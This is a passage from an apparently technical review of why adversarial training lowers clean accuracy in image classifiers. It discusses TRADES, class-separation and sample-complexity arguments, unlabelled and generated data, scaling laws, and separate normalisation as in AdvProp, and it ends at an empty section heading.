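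SIP-AT had higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training in every comparison, but lower than standard training, which reached 93.55% with the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and 73.72% with the bird network. The paper's title also claims better robust accuracy, which the results support only in part. At 1/255, SIP-AT had higher robust accuracy in every comparison, but at 8/255 the WideResNet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by nine percentage points. The ResNet-18 improved in both clean and robust accuracy, but its baseline clean accuracy of 74.39% is low compared with the 79.57% that Tsipras and colleagues reached at the same budget with a different network. On the birds, human marks gave lower clean accuracy but more robustness than gradient marks. Redgrave and Czajka note that the gradient often marked things outside the bird that can help with the prediction, such as a feeder near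 a hummingbird.

They argue that small budgets deserve more weight because people miss such perturbations. In a survey, 330 participants spotted more than 80% of images perturbed at 8/255 but almost always missed those perturbed at 1/255. The argument may be fair for systems that a person monitors, but many classifiers run without human monitoring.

The theory of non-robust features would predict this pattern of higher clean accuracy and lower resistance to large perturbations. Any weakening of the training attack should also produce it, and leaving some pixels alone weakens the attack. Redgrave and Czajka did not report a control that spared the same number of randomly chosen pixels. They did include friendly adversarial training, which uses the mildest perturbation that still causes an error and protects no particular pixels. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, it reached 63.02% clean accuracy,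 within a point of SIP-AT, and 15.49% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 13.00% for SIP-AT. Much of SIP-AT's gain in clean accuracy may therefore come from the milder attack and not from the features it was meant to save.

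## CIFAR-10 and how much of the accuracy loss more data removes

Under the data model, nothing can restore the lost clean accuracy, but under the superposition account, a larger network might. The loss could also occur because the training sets are too small. Researchers have compared these explanations mostly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Unless stated otherwise, the CIFAR-10 figures below are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which some papers round to 0.031.

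In an early wide residual network trained by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 percentage points, and raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, point out that standard and adversarial training both reach 100% clean accuracy on the training images, and that adversarial training reaches 100% on them even under attack. A network of this size can therefore represent a function that is accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, and the loss appears only on new ones. This weakens the explanation that the network has too little capacity, though a network could memorise its training set and still lack the capacity for a rule that generalises.

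### Clean error and boundary error

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. An input counts as a robust error if the score has the wrong sign anywhere within the budget. The unaltered input is itself within the budget, so every clean error is also a robust error. In the remaining cases the classifier is right about x but changes its prediction somewhere within distance ε, which means that x lies close to the decision boundary. No input belongs to both groups, so their shares add up:

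$$R_{rob}(f) = R_{nat}(f) + R_{bdy}(f)$$

Robust error is the sum of clean (or natural) error and boundary error. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has a robust error of 54.2%, made up of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error. Their standard network has a robust error of 96.5%, made up of 4.8% clean error and 91.7% boundary error.

This equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply that lowering one part raises the other. To show that the two can conflict, Zhang and colleagues cut the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε and gave neighbouring stripes opposite labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. The example is limited because the attacker changes the correct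 label along with the input, while people who study small image perturbations normally assume that the correct label stays the same.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,L(f(x),\,y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x),\,f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the altered one, and penalises the largest difference that PGD can find. It pushes the decision boundary away from the data without using the label. (The search has to start from a slightly shifted image, because at x itself the second term is at its minimum and has no gradient to follow.) The number 1/λ sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 and tested the networks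 with 20 steps of PGD:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4, but raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only one point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

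Some of the early accuracy loss came from the training objective. With a wide residual network and 1/λ = 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network under a comparable attack. With 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% and 56.61%. But the same architecture reached 95.29% clean accuracy with standard training, so most of the clean accuracy loss remained.

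### Distances between the classes

The trade-off would be unavoidable if images of different classes lay so close together that a small perturbation could turn one into the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances. For each training image they found the nearest training image of a different class, and they did the same for each test image. The smallest distances in the ℓ∞ norm were:

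| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a handful of images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. The distance between classes should be compared with 2ε, because an attacker can move each of two images towards the other by ε. In CIFAR-10, even the closest two images from different classes differ by 54 of the 255 steps in at least one colour value, while two perturbations together can close a gap of only 16 steps.

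Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other. For each class i, with 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ as the set of all its possible images, define

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

and predict the class with the smallest value. An unaltered image has distance 0 to its own class and at least 2r to the others. A perturbation of size less than r changes each distance by less than r, so its own class remains the closest. If the distance of 0.212 held for all CIFAR-10-like images, an attacked image would be within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other. The scores also change slowly as the image changes, a property called local Lipschitzness, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not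 intrinsic to image classification.

The theorem is sound, but the measurements don't establish its premise, which concerns all images that could occur. Adding images to a sample can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. Yang and colleagues note that the classes in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because normal distributions are unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yet with 10,000 weak features of standard deviation 1, even the closest of billions of pairs from different classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while 2ε is 0.12. A sample of that size from the model would therefore show widely separated classes, although the trade-off in the model is unavoidable.

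Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs must be rare, because none appear in the test sets, so high clean and robust accuracy on those test sets should be possible. This is reasonable for the benchmarks, but the classifier in the proof needs the distance to images that nobody has collected. Using the training images instead turns it into a nearest-neighbour classifier. A new picture of a cat might then lie 0.4 from the nearest cat in the training set and 0.3 from the nearest dog, and it would be misclassified even though the classes are separated.

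Results from the same study also suggest that the networks had difficulty learning from the available images. With standard training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 100% on the training images and 93.81% on the test images. With adversarial training, it was 99.84% and 83.51%, so the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, grew from about 6 points to about 16. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network had a gap of almost 50 points, with 43.51% accuracy on the test images. Adversarial training also made the network much smoother. The steepest change in output found near each test image fell from an average of about 426 to 26, so a lack of smoothness alone cannot explain the lost clean accuracy.

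Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training and often improves results on new images. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES at its heaviest weighting raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%, but clean accuracy only from 84.46% to 84.69%. Adding it to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Their most accurate robust network on CIFAR-10 reached 86.43% on clean images, still more than 7 points below standard training.

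### How many examples robustness needs

An accurate classifier may need few training examples and a robust one many, even when both exist. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes with normally distributed features. The label y is +1 or −1, and

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$$

where g is random noise with standard deviation 1 in each of the d features, and the vector θ* has length √d. The noise level σ may be as high as a constant times d^{1/4}.

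Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The simplest learner takes a single training example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier. For a new input with label +1, the score w·x averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The score is almost never negative, so one example gives nearly perfect clean accuracy.

The weights still contain all the noise of that single example. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.3 lowers the score by 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights. The absolute weights average about 4, mostly because of noise, so the attack subtracts about 12,000 and causes most inputs to be misclassified. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks and their average absolute value falls to about 1.5. The same attack then subtracts only about 4,500, and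 the score almost always stays positive.

In general, averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack fails once ε times this noise is small compared with the true weight of about 1, which requires n to be of the order ε²σ², or ε²√d when σ is near its upper limit. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every possible learning algorithm. If n is at most a constant times

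$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

the expected robust accuracy is hardly better than guessing. For a fixed budget, robustness can therefore need about √d times as many examples as clean accuracy, apart from the logarithm and constants. An image with 3,072 values has a √d of about 55, but photographs are not two clouds of normal noise, so this is no estimate for CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues also explain why MNIST is so much easier. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier can first round each feature to the nearer of the two values, which removes any small perturbation. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adding this rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed to be robust. Rounding would destroy much of the picture in CIFAR-10. There,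 an adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but had only 47% robust accuracy on the test images.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a related theorem that bears on the argument from class distances. In the family of distributions it considers, the sign of one feature always gives the label, so a simple linear method can learn to classify new inputs perfectly. A perfectly robust classifier also exists for every distribution in the family, but finding it takes more data. Ordinary networks show that accuracy is learnable from 50,000 images, and human vision may show that a robust and accurate classifier is possible, but by this theorem it does not follow that robustness is learnable from the same images.

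These results explain low robust accuracy better than they explain the loss of clean accuracy. In the normal model, averaging more examples improves both kinds of accuracy, so the theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training would make a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs.

### Correct labels that raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues supplied that reason in their 2019 paper, using a problem in which accuracy and robustness do not conflict. The task is to predict the value of a single input x rounded to the nearest whole number, and most inputs are already whole numbers. A perturbation moves an input slightly up or down, for example from 3 to 3.1, without changing the correct output. The true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number, so it is robust as well as accurate.

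With few training points, standard training draws a straight line through them. The line matches the true staircase at whole numbers, where most test inputs lie, but not between them. Adversarial training must also fit the perturbed points, which are correctly labelled but force the curve to be flat around each training point. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with cubic splines, smooth curves that fit the points while bending as little as possible. A spline that is flat at the last training point tends to stay flat beyond it while the staircase keeps rising, so the spline makes large errors on whole numbers outside the training range. With enough training data, the points cover the whole range and these errors disappear.

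The later paper shows this with a linear example. Suppose the true rule is y = θ*·x with θ* = (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Of the many rules that fit this point, the learner chooses the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which is (0, 0, 1). Suppose we then add the altered input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the shortest solution splits them equally, giving (½, ½, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1, but moves the second away from its true value of 0.

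The effect on clean error depends on which features vary most in the test data. If the features vary independently around zero with variances λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the average squared error is λ₁ for the original rule and (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 for the new one. The additional point therefore increases the error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, the error rises from 1 to 2.5. This happens even though the labels contain no noise, the new point is correct, and the learner could represent the true rule. Where the data don't determine the rule, the learner favors short solutions regardless of which directions matter for the test inputs, and this causes the harm. If the training points and their perturbations span all directions, the data fully determine the rule and the harm disappears.

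This is an analogy for CIFAR-10, because a deep network does not explicitly choose the shortest solution. Raghunathan and colleagues checked its main prediction by training on subsets of the dataset. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as the subsets grew, and they extrapolated that enough data would remove the loss. The trend supports their account, but the extrapolation is to a dataset larger than the labelled CIFAR-10 data they had.

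### A gap that grows and then shrinks

This result can be consistent with the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the loss of clean accuracy appeared and grew as the training sets became larger. The loss is the difference between two rising accuracy curves, so it can grow and then shrink as data is added. Suppose that standard training gives 50%, 85% and 95% clean accuracy at three increasing training-set sizes, and adversarial training gives 51%, 75% and 90%. Adversarial training then gains 1 point at the smallest size, but loses 10 points at the middle size and 5 at the largest.

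The benefit at the smallest size is the data-augmentation effect that Tsipras and colleagues described. With more images, standard training can start to use non-robust features, and its accuracy rises first. Later it has little left to gain, while adversarial training still benefits from added images. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) of the same pattern for small perturbations in a simple model, where the gap grows, then shrinks, and vanishes with unlimited data. Min and colleagues found that the gap remains however much data there is when perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer.

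This removes the logical contradiction but doesn't explain why the two groups saw different trends on subsets of the same 50,000 images. The size at which the gap peaks presumably depends on the network, budget and training settings. There is some evidence of this from MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean error most with few training images. As the number of images grew, adversarial and standard training converged, without the reversal Tsipras and colleagues had reported. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the disagreement to different starting weights, which had made their own training more successful.

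### Unlabelled and generated images

If missing data causes the accuracy loss, additional images should reduce it, and TRADES suggests that many of them need no labels. In robust self-training, a network with standard training first labels a large set of unlabelled images. A second network then trains on these and the original images, with both an ordinary loss and a loss on perturbed copies. The first network's labels are sometimes wrong, but its clean accuracy is high, so they help the second network classify ordinary images correctly.

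In the linear example, the method still requires the first two weights to add up to 1, but it picks the solution whose predictions on unlabelled inputs differ least from those of the standard rule. With variances of 1 and 9, this gives the weights (0.9, 0.1, 1), because a change in the second weight affects predictions more. The clean error is then 0.1, compared with 1 for the standard rule and 2.5 for the rule fitted to the additional point. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, assuming unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has higher clean error than the standard rule, and its robust error equals its clean error.

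For CIFAR-10, the experiments in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) drew on 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself had come. Most of its pictures show other things, so a trained network selected the 50,000 most suitable ones for each class, 500,000 in all. Raghunathan and colleagues compared several training methods, using 20 steps of PGD as the attack:

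| Training | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training with PGD, which adds unlabelled images, recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points. But the unlabelled images help standard training too. When standard and adversarial training both use them, the gap in clean accuracy is 4.6 points, so the additional data removed about two fifths of the original loss.

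Labels seem to matter little for robust accuracy. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that adding unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave more than 95% of the gain in robust accuracy expected from the same number of labelled ones. Both gains are relative to a network trained on only 4,000 labelled images.

The kind of perturbation matters more. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, using the worst of ten random versions of each image. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy under the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised these figures further, to 95.8% and 75.1%. Training on worst-case inputs therefore does not by itself reduce clean accuracy, at least when the changes resemble the variation in ordinary photographs.

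Later work replaced collected photographs with images generated by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images step by step and can produce as many as training needs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that training with such images gave 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, which is 11.66 and 8.03 points higher than the earlier result used for comparison. Its best CIFAR-10 network had 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

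It is less obvious why generated images help, because a generator trained on the original dataset uses no new photographs. It may supply plausible variations that the classifier's training would not otherwise include. New photographs can still help if they are used to train the generator. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised clean accuracy by 2.06 points and robust accuracy by 1.84. With a generator pretrained on ImageNet, clean accuracy was 4.24 points higher than in an earlier published result and robust accuracy 4.64 points higher, though the two comparisons may not share a baseline.

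### Scaling up, and images that people misread

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. One of them is

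$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

with N as the number of weights and D as the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last remains however large they become. The quality of the generated images affects both B′ and E′, so better images make added data more useful and also lower the limit. The measure of quality compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match.

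The formulas accurately predicted results for two generator settings left out of the fitting. They also suggested that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their datasets. A smaller network, trained on more images than the previous record holder but with the same amount of computation, reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% under AutoAttack. The largest network, trained on 500 million images, reached 93.68% and 73.71%. A third, trained only on generated images, reached 93.27% and 71.7%.

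The best of these networks is about 1.6 points below the 95.29% that Zhang and colleagues obtained with standard training, so by this measure data and scale have removed most of the original loss. But that standard network was smaller and was trained on only the 50,000 original images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 classifier at about 100%, and against that figure the gap is about 6 points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because neither uses a standard network of the same size trained on the same generated images.

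Robust accuracy is much further from its ceiling. The formulas predict that it would plateau near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this plateau would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹. This extrapolation depends heavily on the chosen formula, and a new architecture or training method could change the constants.

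To see whether the plateau had some other cause, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked images, and the people then classified the originals. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

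Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, often because the attack had produced a recognisable animal or object of another class. In the rest, the original object had become too unclear to identify. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

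The three raters were all members of the research team, and three people are too few for a precise estimate. The images are also very small. The attacks targeted the network, so the result does not measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them. The result still weakens both arguments that a perfect classifier exists. An image that people assign to another class can be only 8 steps away, even though the nearest real CIFAR-10 image of another class may be 54 steps away. A classifier that kept the original label for such an image would score well on the benchmark but disagree with people. For these images, human vision does not show that accuracy and robustness are compatible at this budget.

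### Changing the training instead of the data

Other methods try to reduce the accuracy loss by changing what the network learns from each image. TRADES pulls together the outputs for a clean image and its altered copy, even if the network misclassifies the clean one. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) explains that a later method, MART, treats correctly and incorrectly classified images separately and adds a further penalty for the incorrect ones.

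A more recent approach starts from a network already trained on ImageNet and limits how much adversarial training can change it. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured the gradient of the adversarial loss for every weight of such a network while training it on CIFAR-10. The 5% of weights with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total. Their method, SAFT, first finds these weights in one pass over the training data, then updates only them.

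SAFT updated only 3.6% of the weights in ViT-B, a transformer network for images, but had higher robust accuracy under each of four attacks than adversarial training of all the weights. Its clean accuracy was 3.04 points higher than that of LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Wang and colleagues propose that robustness depends on a small group of weights, so the rest can keep the values they had after training on clean images.

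Their evidence for such a group is mixed. When they set the selected 5% of weights to zero in an adversarially trained network, robust accuracy fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas removing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%. But clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights matter for classification in general. Even before any weights were removed, the network's clean and robust accuracy were lower than Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, though the architectures differ. SAFT reduces the memory that adversarial training needs and may preserve more clean accuracy for a given network, but these figures do not show that it can replace the hundreds of millions of additional images that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best results.

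## Separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images

Training on adversarial images can sometimes raise clean accuracy above that of standard training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) achieved this on ImageNet with AdvProp, the method they introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They added adversarial images to the training data to improve recognition of ordinary photographs rather than resistance to attack.

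### Batch normalisation and the AdvProp procedure

AdvProp changes a network's batch normalisation layers, which keep activations in a steady range during training. For each channel, such a layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations over the current batch of images. It then turns each activation a into

$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are the normalisation statistics. Gradient descent trains the scale γ and the offset β along with the network's other weights. At test time, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ recorded during training, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

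The mean and standard deviation used in batch normalisation may suit neither kind of image if a batch mixes clean and adversarial ones. Suppose a channel's activations average 2 on clean images and 4 on adversarial images, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An evenly mixed batch has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an average clean activation becomes −0.7 before scaling, instead of 0. Xie and colleagues proposed that this mismatch is a main reason why adversarial images had lowered clean accuracy in earlier work.

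AdvProp therefore gives every normalisation layer a main set of statistics, scales and offsets for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial images. Both kinds of image share all other weights θ. With φ_main and φ_aux as the learned scales and offsets, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi_{main},\,\phi_{aux}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,L(\theta,\phi_{main},x,y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\phi_{aux},x+\delta,y)\right]$$

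Each training step starts with a batch of clean images. PGD attacks the network, using the auxiliary set, to produce an altered copy of each image. The clean batch then passes through the network with the main set, and the altered batch with the auxiliary set. The sum of the two losses determines the weight update. After training, Xie and colleagues discard the auxiliary set, so the finished network is no larger or slower than a standard one.

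### ImageNet results by network size

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. They tried ℓ∞ budgets of 1 to 4 steps out of 255, at most half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The clean accuracies were:

| Network | Standard training | AdvProp, ε = 4 | AdvProp, best ε | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
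| B0 | 77.3% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 0.3 |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.6% | 0.4 |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 0.2 |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 0.2 |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.3 |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0.6 |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.6 |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 0.7 |

The three smallest networks gained accuracy only when the attack was weaker than ε = 4. Because Xie and colleagues chose the best attack strength on the same images they used to report accuracy, these small gains are probably slightly overstated. The gains for B5 to B7 are more convincing because they appeared at every attack strength. The improvement was larger on altered or unusually difficult photographs. B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified, hard-to-classify photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images with their local textures removed.

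Xie and colleagues isolated the effect of the second set by training the same networks on the same mixture of images with a single shared set, at ε = 4. AdvProp beat the shared set by 0.9 points for B0, about 0.5 for the middle sizes, and 0.1 for B7. With the shared set, B0 was therefore about 1.1 points worse than with standard training, while B7 was 0.6 points better. Most of B7's gain came from the adversarial images and did not need separate normalisation.

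Size alone doesn't explain this. Among ResNets, an older family of networks, even the 200-layer version lost 1.4 points with shared normalisation but gained 0.8 with AdvProp. The 50-layer version lost 3.2 points with shared normalisation and gained 0.4 with AdvProp. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which aims to reduce the computation AdvProp needs, reports a gain of 0.8 points for the 50-layer network in its own re-implementation of AdvProp.

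Xie and colleagues regard adversarial images as data augmentation that prevents overfitting, which is consistent with large networks benefiting more. Clean images also still make up half of the training data. When the team trained B3 on adversarial images alone, its accuracy was only 78.2%, a loss of 3.5 points, which is closer to the usual result of adversarial training.

### Testing the explanation from activation statistics

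The idea that clean and adversarial images need separate statistics came from Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained a 152-layer ResNet on both kinds of image, with a separate set of statistics for each, and plotted the running means and variances of 20 channels. The two sets differed clearly, with larger values for adversarial images. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compares two 26-layer ResNets, one trained only on clean images and one only on adversarial images, and also finds very different statistics.

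Both comparisons change the network as well as the images. In the first, the two kinds of image share convolutional filters but pass through different scales and offsets, which alter the activations that later layers receive. The second uses networks whose weights all differ. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recomputed the statistics with the same scales and offsets for both kinds of image, and most of the difference disappeared. In a standard network, adversarial perturbations of 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of that size, but accuracy was 0% on the adversarial images and 86.6% on the noisy ones. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how much a perturbation reduces accuracy.

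The same researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and adversarial images at 8/255. In one version, only the normalisation layer's scales and offsets were separate for the two kinds of image, and in another only its statistics were.

| What is separate | Set used at test time | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shared | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
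| Statistics, scales and offsets | Main | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| | Auxiliary | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Scales and offsets only | Main | 94.74% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| | Auxiliary | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Statistics only | Main | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |
| | Auxiliary | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |

Separating only the scales and offsets gave almost the same clean accuracy as full separation, while separating only the statistics left it more than five points lower. Separating the statistics still improved robustness at 8/255, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.03% to about 43%. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 10.64% with separate statistics, compared with 23.43% with separate scales and offsets.

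Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) had already reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*. With a 50-layer ResNet, shared statistics and separate scales and offsets matched AdvProp on clean and robust accuracy. They also tried layer and group normalisation, which compute statistics for each image alone and so cannot mix statistics from clean and adversarial images. With shared scales and offsets, robust accuracy still fell almost to zero by the end of training, which suggests that mixed statistics were not the problem.

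Xie and Yuille had found the opposite for group normalisation, with 39.0% accuracy after 2,000 steps of PGD. Their attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, while the attack used by Rebuffi and colleagues could produce any wrong class, which is easier. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference, though the two experiments also used different budgets and networks.

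Ordinary data augmentation gives the same pattern. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on weakly and strongly altered images and assigned the weakly altered ones to the main normalisation set. Accuracy was 96.1% both with everything shared and with separate statistics, and 96.3% with fully separate sets. When they assigned unaltered images to the main set instead, accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with training on strongly altered images alone, even though unaltered images match the test images best.

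Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the network is learning two tasks, clean classification and robust classification, and needs some separate weights for each. To test this, they shared all the normalisation layers and gave the network two final linear classifiers. At a training budget of 16/255, one classifier had 91.43% clean accuracy and almost no robustness, and the other had 60.72% clean accuracy and 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. This supports the idea that separate weights allow two kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't explain why adversarial images would improve clean classification. They didn't improve it in this experiment, since a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images reached 94.0% clean accuracy.

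Xie and Yuille also found that the same filters can be used for both clean and adversarial images. They took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean images for a few epochs. Its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, compared with 78.9% for standard training, so retraining these layers recovered nearly two thirds of the lost accuracy. When they instead took a standard network and retrained its normalisation layers on adversarial images, its robust accuracy was 0%.

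### Vision transformers

Vision transformers offer a further test because they normally use layer normalisation, which has no batch statistics. They divide an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and combine information across tokens over many layers. They usually also include a learned classification token that does not come from any patch.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, on clean ImageNet images and adversarial ones with a budget of 4/255. Clean and adversarial images had separate classification tokens but shared all other weights, so the second token added only 768 weights. With the clean token, clean accuracy was 83.56%, or 0.92 points above standard training, and further changes raised it to 83.76%. With the adversarial token, accuracy was 49.87% under 40 steps of PGD. A version with no separate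 weights retained no robustness. AdvProp's benefit therefore does not require batch normalisation, and very few separate weights can be enough.

The attack used in training still mattered. When Rebuffi and colleagues replaced two-step PGD with either of two single-step attacks, clean accuracy fell more than a percentage point below that of standard training, and the robustness disappeared. They suspect the network learned to resist the single-step perturbations so easily that these perturbations no longer improved its training.

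*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) also reports higher clean accuracy for vision transformers. Its method builds perturbations from coarse and fine patterns shared across images, instead of computing new ones for each image. Accuracy improved about as much as with individual perturbations, and training was up to 70% faster.

### Robustness depends on the set and the attack

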